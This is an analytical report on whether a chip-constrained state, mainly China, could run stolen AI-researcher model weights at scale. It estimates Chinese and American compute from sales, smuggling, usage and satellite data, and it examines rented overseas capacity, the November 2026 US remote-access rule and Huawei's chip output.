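# Could a State Short of Chips Run Stolen AI Researchers at Scale?

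## What stealing a model provides and what it leaves out

Stealing an AI model usually means copying its weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Several AI companies are trying to build models that can do AI research themselves. A government that obtained the weights of such a model could in principle run many copies of it as researchers to build better models. How many copies it could run, and whether they would make progress, would depend on computing power ("compute"), which comes from specialised chips that stealing the weights does not provide.

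### The file and the hardware

RAND, an American policy research institute, defines weights as all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. Developers spend heavily on data, algorithms and compute to produce them, and a thief gets them without repeating that spending.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The computer splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the model's weights as fixed numbers. This produces one new token, which the computer adds to the text before repeating the procedure for the next. The process works the same way regardless of who trained the model or who owns the data center. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes Chinese models running on American hardware, and Hugging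 Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-produced chips have started to run popular models too.

A stolen model still needs suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts most often use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take thirteen of them just to hold the model. Moving a model to another manufacturer's chips also takes software engineering, and Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and hard to fix. A state with capable engineers could still run the model, though it would take longer to set up and run less efficiently.

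Once the model is in memory, the same chips can run many copies (running instances) of it at once, each working on its own task. One might debug a program while another reads experimental results. The copies share one set of weights, but each needs some of the chips' time and some memory for the text it is working on.

A thief who takes only the weights does not get the training data, the training code, the lab's records of what it tried and abandoned or, most importantly, the lab's chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s (plausible range 1.25 to 2.19 million). A state that copied an OpenAI model then would have had to run it on whatever chips it already had, most of which were presumably in use for other work.

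### Three uses for the same chips

A thief needs chips to run copies of the stolen model, to do experiments, and to train a successor. Experiment compute is the computing power used for trial training runs and other tests of research ideas. Training a successor matters because the stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft while the original lab keeps working, and most improvements in training methods help only when somebody trains a new model with them.

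One research idea can use all three. Say a copy looks for a way for models to handle long documents with less compute. It reads earlier results, works out a change to the model's design and writes the code, all of which is inference. It then runs trials on pairs of small models, one with the change and one without, at several sizes, to see whether the benefit holds up as the models grow. These trials use experiment compute. Grading the trial models is technically inference, since it means running them, but it also counts as experiment compute because its purpose is to test the idea. The copy then studies the results, finds a mistake in its code and runs the trials again.

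If the change still looks good, it goes into a larger confirming run, since a design that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. That run also uses experiment compute, and far more of it. The change enters the recipe for the successor only after the confirming run succeeds. The successor's final training run is the third use of compute.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one copy of the model works on an idea for ten days using a tenth of a chip, or one chip-day in total. Testing the idea in eight small trials, each using 50 chips for a day, takes another 400 chip-days, and a confirming run on 1,000 chips for ten days takes 10,000. A state with 100,000 chips has a million chip-days available over those ten days. It could test about 96 ideas through the confirming run, or about 2,500 through the small trials alone. It could also run a million copies and test nothing. None of these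 choices would leave anything for training a successor.

If the copy instead had to think for months to find an idea, and could test it in an hour on one chip, nearly all the compute would go to inference. So the amount of testing an idea needs, and how far careful thought can replace that testing, matter as much as the number of chips.

Real labs also have to choose how to divide their compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists training new models, experimenting with new designs and running existing models among the uses of a large stock of chips. It adds that if AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, a lead in total inference compute could become the key to a lead in capabilities. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training rather than serving customers.

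### Counting chips

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100e value by dividing its theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. In 8-bit operations, each number is stored in 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes calculation faster but increases rounding error.

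The B300-equivalent, or B300e, is the same kind of unit based on a newer Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 accounts for most of the computing power Nvidia now sells. Epoch AI rates the GB200, a chip of the same generation, at 2.53 H100e and puts the equivalent B300 product in the same class. One B300e is therefore about 2.5 H100e, so 1 million H100e is about 400,000 B300e.

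Not every published figure in "B300-equivalents" converts at 2.5 H100e each. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) equates 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips with 55,000 B300-equivalents, or five to one. But a 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e by the 8-bit figures in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Five of them come to about 3.8 H100e rather than 2.5, probably because the Institute for Progress counted the B300's speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 cannot do natively. Multiplying its figure by 2.5 would understate the computing power of those Huawei chips by about a third.

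Even a consistent count in H100e measures only arithmetic speed. Memory capacity, the amount of data a chip can hold, determines how many chips a model needs and how much room is left for the copies' working text. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from its memory. The table combines Epoch AI's arithmetic ratings with memory figures from two references by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and *Chip Specifications*. The B300's bandwidth is the figure that ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives for that chip's generation.

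| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 H100e | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second |
| H200 | 1 H100e | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| B200 | about 2.5 H100e | 180 GB | 8 TB per second |
| B300 | about 2.5 H100e | 268 GB usable | 8 TB per second |

The H100 and H200 contain the same processor and count the same in H100e. The H200 is better for inference because it has more and faster memory. ChinaTalk compares a chip with too little memory bandwidth to a chef with superb knife skills who has only one narrow hallway to the pantry. The ingredients arrive too slowly for the chef's speed to matter.

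An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. To produce one token, it has to read each weight that the model uses and perform two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. If each weight takes up one byte, an H100 serving a single copy of the model would use about a third of one per cent of its arithmetic capacity and spend the rest of its time waiting for memory. Serving many copies together uses more of that capacity, because the chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each copy. By this rough calculation, the arithmetic would take as long as the memory reads at around 295 copies. Real systems tend to hit other limits first, because the chip must also store and read each copy's working text, which the copies do not share.

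Training has less of this problem because it processes many tokens at once. The chip does a large amount of calculation each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The Institute for Progress makes the same distinction between training and running models. At the prices it gives, the H200 offers about the same memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300 but only 70 per cent of the 8-bit arithmetic, which makes it nearly as good a purchase for running models and a clearly worse one for training them.

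The difference matters most for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to satisfy American export rules. It has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. A million H20s would count as roughly 150,000 H100e in a national total. If ChinaTalk is right, they could run at least as many copies as a million H100s, provided the model fits in their memory. They would add much less to experiment compute, because trial training runs need fast arithmetic. A state with a mix of chips could run copies on its H20s and keep its faster chips for experiments, so the mix matters as well as the total.

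Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, offers a partial remedy with an Epoch AI index that rates chips for inference by their memory and the links between them, as well as by arithmetic. The links matter because a large model sits on several chips that must constantly exchange data, and ChinaTalk notes that this traffic moves far more slowly than data within a chip. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Most estimates of national computing power still use H100e, which suits questions about experiments and training fairly well but gives only a rough guide to the number of copies.

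### Why China

As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but people still direct it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. A November test in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the group's real work tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. An automated researcher is a system that can do most of a research scientist's or engineer's job, including choosing and running experiments. Such a system does not yet exist, so the theft of one is hypothetical.

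Leaving motive aside, China is the natural case to study because it has strong AI developers and too few chips. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. A country that close behind has engineers who could put a stolen model to use. China is short of chips largely because of export controls by the United States and its allies on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese technology firms repeatedly name the shortage as the greatest bottleneck in their AI work.

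China is also the country whose chips outside analysts have tried hardest to count, partly because American policy depends on how many it has. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as central to the debate over American technology controls.

If China had the weights of an automated researcher but only its own access to chips, two quantities would matter most: the number of copies it could run at once, and the compute it would have left for experiments to test the copies' ideas.

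## Estimates of Chinese and American computing power

No reliable public count of China's AI chips exists, so analysts add up chip sales, work backwards from AI use in China, or measure data centres in satellite images. Published ratios of American to Chinese capacity range from just over two to one to eleven to one, largely because they measure different things.

### How far ahead the United States is

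In *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, Pilz and Khan model chip shipments and who has access to the chips. They project that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 11 times as much installed compute (chips physically inside the country) as China. The ratio is 8.1 to 1 for accessible compute, which they assign to the home country of whoever uses it, including capacity that companies rent abroad. For the top five AI developers on each side, they estimate a ratio of 10 to 1 and see an 80 per cent chance that the true ratio is between 6 and 18.

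The drop from 11 to 8.1 gives a rough idea of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. If the American total were the same by location and by user, Chinese users would have about 36 per cent more compute than is located in China. But American companies also use data centres abroad, and if that makes the American total larger when counted by user, 36 per cent is an underestimate.

Pilz and Khan also give a ratio for memory bandwidth, which is only 6.2 to 1. This ratio is probably the better guide to how many copies of a model each country could run. China does better on this measure partly because its H20 chips have fast memory. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e to the national total.

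Other estimates of the national gap are similar. Customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That ratio of roughly seven to one matches Dan Wang's figure. Parrack (2026) uses nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October essay for the research organisation Forethought. A year earlier, Tao (2025) cited shares of about 70 and 15 per cent in *China's AI compute centers*, a ratio of a little under five to one.

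These estimates rely on methods too different to establish a trend, but a widening gap would make sense. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If new chips are divided more unevenly between the two countries than existing ones, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power will rise.

### Adding up China's chips

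Estimating how many copies of a stolen model China could run requires an absolute figure for its computing power, not just a ratio. The most detailed public estimate is Aqib Zakaria's count for ChinaTalk in spring 2026. He estimated how many chips China had obtained from each source, converted them to H100e and added them together. The total was about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article rounds the same count to 2.7 million.

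Legal purchases from foreign companies account for about 460,000 H100e. Zakaria is most confident in this part of the estimate because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much of their business in China. Nearly half of this total is H20s. The rest is mostly Nvidia A100s, A800s and H800s. Nvidia made the last two models for China under earlier, looser rules.

Chinese manufacturers supplied another 904,000 H100e, with an interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. More than three quarters came from two Huawei chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms made the rest. Company reports make these sales fairly easy to count, but the chips' performance is harder to determine. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power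 by official specifications, which may not reflect actual performance.

Smuggled chips add an estimated 452,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 193,500 to 1.3 million. Zakaria estimated this interval with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picked a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times.

The largest and least certain part is the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria started from known and reported data-centre projects, above all one that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses in the Malaysian state of Johor. He then multiplied the result to allow for unreported projects. The true uncertainty may be greater than his range suggests. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million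 H100e, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate.

Without the rented compute, the count is about 1.8 million H100e inside China. This number is more relevant to a government that wants to run a stolen model on hardware it physically controls. The count includes burnt-out and unused chips, so the number in use is lower.

Chinese official figures provide a rough check. Tao reports an official total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, or 788 quintillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At an H100's 16-bit speed, which is about half its 8-bit speed, that equals roughly 800,000 H100e. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited in a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. If that figure is also for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to Zakaria's total for chips inside China. But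 it would mean that China's compute doubled in six months, while the market research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 EFLOPS by then. The authorities may have changed what they count.

### The smuggled share

Smuggled chips include some of the most powerful in China, and sellers' accounts do not show where they ended up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two separate estimates to give a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

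One of Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled computing power starts from indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases add up to about 280,000 H100e, and two of them make up nine tenths of that. Most of these allegations have not been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total. It then raises the figure to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent. No data on chip smuggling could confirm that rate, and Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

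The other estimate starts from the market for these chips inside China, using journalists' reports of how many sellers they found and how many chips those sellers handled. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by a likely yearly volume for each, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. The result is very uncertain because the volumes Epoch AI considers plausible range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. The median is 700,000 H100e, and the interval extends to 2.3 million.

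Epoch AI gives more weight to the court and press evidence, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the market estimate. Epoch AI combines the two by averaging random draws from their distributions, which raises the median because both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

Epoch AI's figure is 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e, although their estimates of the number of chips are much closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, each worth 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. Using Epoch AI's figure in ChinaTalk's count would raise the total inside China to about 2 million H100e and the total with rentals to about 3 million.

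Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100 equivalents as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, in line with ChinaTalk's estimate. This agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk took much of its data on legal imports and Huawei's production from Epoch AI.

New evidence can also change these estimates a lot. News of one large criminal case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. Trade statistics provide some independent support for smuggling on this scale. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the largest alleged case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

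### Working backwards from use

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, tried to check Zakaria's count without looking at chip sales. He estimated how much people and organisations in China use AI, and then how many chips that would take. He and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished, and Corvino's central estimate was also 2.8 million H100e.

He first estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance would together need about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Companies using AI models in their own software account for the largest share, about 50,000. About 300 million casual users, who ask an occasional short question, would need only about 1,000.

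Data centres keep some spare capacity, for instance for busy hours. Corvino assumed that inference chips work 55 per cent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e to supply 237,000. He then added 128,000 for training, which he estimated by scaling up from the computing time that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one of its models and making assumptions about how many models other labs train. The result is a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.

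The last step affects the estimate far more than any other. Corvino assumed that only 20 per cent of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, since many are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. He divided 558,000 by 20 per cent to reach 2.8 million. The result would be 1.9 million with 30 per cent and 5.6 million with 10 per cent. He based the 20 per cent on conversations and commonly suggested ranges rather than on measurement.

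This step also appears to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e already include spare inference capacity and training chips that stand idle for most of the year. If 20 per cent is the share of chips working at a given moment, only the compute actually running should be divided by it. Corvino's training total of 298 million H100e-hours a year is equivalent to about 34,000 H100e running constantly. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000, and dividing that by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million H100e. His range of 10 to 30 per cent would give corrected estimates of 2.7 million to 0.9 million. The close match between the two ChinaTalk figures therefore does not strongly confirm them, and Zakaria's count deserves more weight.

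Corvino's estimates of individual uses are still helpful. They suggest that everyday AI services in China keep a few hundred thousand H100e busy, much less than the country seems to own. They also include about 50 million H100e-hours a year for research and experiments outside the main training runs, enough to keep only about 5,700 H100e busy all year. This figure is an assumption about existing practice, so it does not limit how much computing power China could use for experiments.

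Corvino allots 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems. He says he trusts this figure least, because military use leaves almost no public trace. His method would miss a large secret cluster run by the Chinese government. Zakaria's method would include the cluster's chips in the national total if they came through sales he had counted, but it would not show who had them.

### Measuring data centres from above

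*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. This evidence does not depend on sales reports or guesses about use.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment is a good guide to how much power its computers can draw. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each roof. At Horinger, four finished buildings have enough densely packed cooling units for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Other buildings on the campus look almost identical but have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips.

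They then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghost images, which appear when something moves because satellites record each colour at a slightly different time. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running, and the fourth was due to open in December 2026.

The buildings are probably not full, either. *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for server racks in the area. That reduces the total for all four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216. Leaving out the building that had not opened gives 170 megawatts in operation.

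Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with chips it had sold about four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e and each 910B as less, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

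Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's data-centre capacity at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which works out at about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100e. Huawei's chips therefore seem to need about twice as much electricity for the same computing power, so comparing countries by the power capacity of their data centres overstates China's relative computing power.

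*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data-centre capacity building by building and finds more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. But these totals include data centres of every kind, many Chinese facilities are partly empty, and export restrictions limit the supply of chips to fill them. China can build a 100-megawatt facility in under a year, so its ability to run a stolen model would be limited by chips rather than buildings.

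Adding up known AI data centres, by contrast, can give too low a total because it misses any that researchers have not found. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treat totals for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is hard to observe. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Three sites of Horinger's size would hold about 240,000 H100e, roughly an eighth of the 2 million that seem to be in the country. Most of China's chips are probably in smaller sites or ones that outside researchers have not identified.

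### Why the totals differ

The table gives the main totals in H100e. Entries marked "calculated" are sums or conversions of the published figures.

| Quantity | Date | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 20 million | Not given |
| AI chips operating worldwide (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | 12–16 million | Depends on installation time |
| American share of chips sold, at 72% (calculated) | End of 2025 | About 14 million | Not given |
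| Compute accessible to China, from supply (ChinaTalk) | Spring 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| Part of that supply inside China (calculated) | Spring 2026 | 1.8 million | Not given |
| China's chips, from demand (ChinaTalk) | Spring 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |
| Chips smuggled into China (Epoch AI) | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chinese official total (calculated from Tao) | June 2025 | 800,000 | Not given |
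| Huawei's Horinger site (Cottier and Bye) | November 2026 | 81,000 | 36,000–141,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 (calculated from Cottier and Bye) | November 2026 | 1.1 million | Not given |

Estimates depend heavily on their date because the stock of chips is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China's supply is also changing quickly. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Cottier and Bye use an estimate of 907,000 sold by the end of March 2026. The difference is equivalent to almost 200,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk's total is likely to be too low for December 2026.

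Some estimates count chips when they are sold and others when they start working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total for the end of 2025 at 20 million H100e by sales, but at about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. Comparing one country's sales with another's working chips would distort the ratio between the two countries.

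Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that controls them, so chips rented by a Chinese lab count as the cloud company's. The data set left out smuggled chips until 30 April 2026. Earlier that month, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, more than half the number ChinaTalk counts inside China.

The choice of unit matters most for the Pilz and Khan figures, which are in B300e. If they used 4-bit speeds, as the Institute for Progress seems to have done in its earlier comparison, that would explain part of the gap between their 11 to 1 ratio and the 7 to 1 ratio implied by Epoch AI's customs data. Converting their Chinese figures at the usual 2.5 H100e per B300e would then somewhat understate China's computing power.

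Some of the people making these estimates also argue for tighter export controls. In their title, Pilz and Khan state the aim of increasing the American lead, and Zakaria wants rules requiring cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers. Such views could bias the estimates in either direction, since a low Chinese total suggests that controls are working and a high one suggests that they have gaps.

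### Compute at individual labs

National totals include chips that run shopping recommendations, video filters and much else, so the compute of individual developers better indicates how much a leading AI research project uses.

The table combines two sets of figures, both in H100e. The December 2025 figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90 per cent intervals. The figures for the end of 2026 are Pilz and Khan's projections, converted at 2.5 H100e per B300e. Pilz and Khan project about 1.8 million B300e each for OpenAI and Anthropic, 350,000 for ByteDance's AI lab Seed, and 35,000 for DeepSeek.

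| Developer | December 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 4.5 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | – |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 4.5 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | – |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) | – |
| ByteDance Seed | – | 875,000 |
| DeepSeek | – | 87,500 |

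OpenAI's figure for 2025 is the easiest to check because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can supply. Epoch AI converted this into a chip count by estimating which chip models OpenAI was using, and got a broadly similar answer by dividing the company's reported $16 billion of cloud spending by likely rental prices. It had less evidence for Anthropic. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo, and a single Amazon campus in Indiana supplied Anthropic with about 500,000 H100e.

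Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used less than half of them. The same problem affects Chinese companies. ByteDance runs a video platform and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips its researchers get. The estimate of 350,000 B300e for ByteDance Seed is therefore probably less certain than the figures for OpenAI.

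Pilz and Khan's projections imply OpenAI's compute will grow 2.6-fold in 2026 and Anthropic's 3.8-fold. In May, Epoch AI thought both might roughly quadruple, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e and Anthropic a little under 5 million. Pilz and Khan's American figures may therefore be too low.

By Pilz and Khan's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about five times as much compute as ByteDance Seed and about 50 times as much as DeepSeek. Parrack estimates a smaller gap of about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. By either estimate, a Chinese lab that obtained an American model would have far fewer chips to run it on than the company that built it.

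ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for all of China is slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could use its chips for whatever work it chose, but China's belonged to many companies and public bodies, which were already using some of them.

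## How much of that power a Chinese state project could use

If the Chinese government obtained the weights of an automated researcher, it could not run them on all 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. More than a third of that compute is in other countries. Many companies and public bodies hold the rest and have their own uses for it.

### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100e abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, gives almost the same figure for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would equal the total compute, at home and abroad, that ChinaTalk found Chinese companies using in spring 2026.

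A new American rule makes that forecast doubtful. Export controls already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in third countries. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on such rentals. A rule of this kind applies at once, while the public can still comment on it. The aim, according to BIS (2026), is to prevent companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions.

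*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

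Under the rule, compute is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of what Chinese companies seem to rent. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers.

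A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The large Johor site that ChinaTalk counted, which ByteDance uses, is in Malaysia.

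Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions could stop an operator from buying more chips but would not take away the ones it has. Much of the rented capacity could therefore remain available for some time, especially from operators that do not plan to expand.

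It is uncertain how well the United States will enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about whether the government can enforce it and whether it chose the right countries. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm it suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and held back restrictions on the firm for months. On 23 November the department finally added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist.

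However, suppliers reacted quickly to the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended lending to related projects. If these reports are right, the rule was limiting the growth of rented capacity within weeks.

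### Stolen weights on foreign servers

Even if rented chips remained available, a government might not want to put stolen weights on them. Whoever runs a data centre has physical control of its machines and might copy the weights or let another government do so. The thief would then lose much of its advantage. Foreign servers could also hold evidence of the theft, within reach of investigators from the United States or governments friendly to it. And the operator could cut off access at any time, perhaps during a long training run.

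The government would have good reason to keep the weights on hardware inside China, so it is safer to assume that none of the 1.03 million H100e of rented chips would run copies of the stolen model. A government in a great hurry might still accept the risks, since these chips include some of the best available to Chinese companies.

Rented capacity could still help indirectly. If Chinese companies ran ordinary services on rented chips abroad, the government could take more of their chips at home without disrupting those services. The project could also rent chips abroad for trial runs on small models that don't need the stolen weights, although this could reveal its ideas. Enforcing the November rule would therefore make a project inside China harder to run, even if the project itself never rented a chip.

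### What Huawei can add

A project confined to China would rely increasingly on Huawei for chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed, Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

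At a seventh of a B300 each, 1.5 million chips equal about 214,000 B300e. But Somala and Bye also rate the Ascend 950 at half an H100, which gives 750,000 H100e, or 300,000 B300e. The two results probably differ because the comparison with the B300 uses 4-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic. For simplicity, both calculations treat all of Huawei's 2026 chips as Ascend 950s.

Other estimates are lower. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute piece, cites Institute for Progress estimates of 62,000 to 160,000 B300e for Huawei in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) tested a scenario it considered very generous to Huawei, in which the company makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's computing power would still fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

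Memory could hold production back further. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) discussed CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, among the bottlenecks in China's chip production. For example, if Huawei had processors for 1.5 million chips but memory for only a million, its output would drop by a third, to between 143,000 and 200,000 B300e. Huawei could instead put less memory in each chip, but then each chip could serve fewer copies.

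Huawei's chips can run large models in commercial use, at least when the developer has adapted the model to them. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Live traffic is better evidence than a specification sheet because it requires software that works reliably for many users at once. But DeepSeek's statement does not show how efficiently the chips ran or how they would handle a larger model. DeepSeek also knew its own model thoroughly, while engineers with a stolen model would have to adapt an unfamiliar design, probably built for other hardware.

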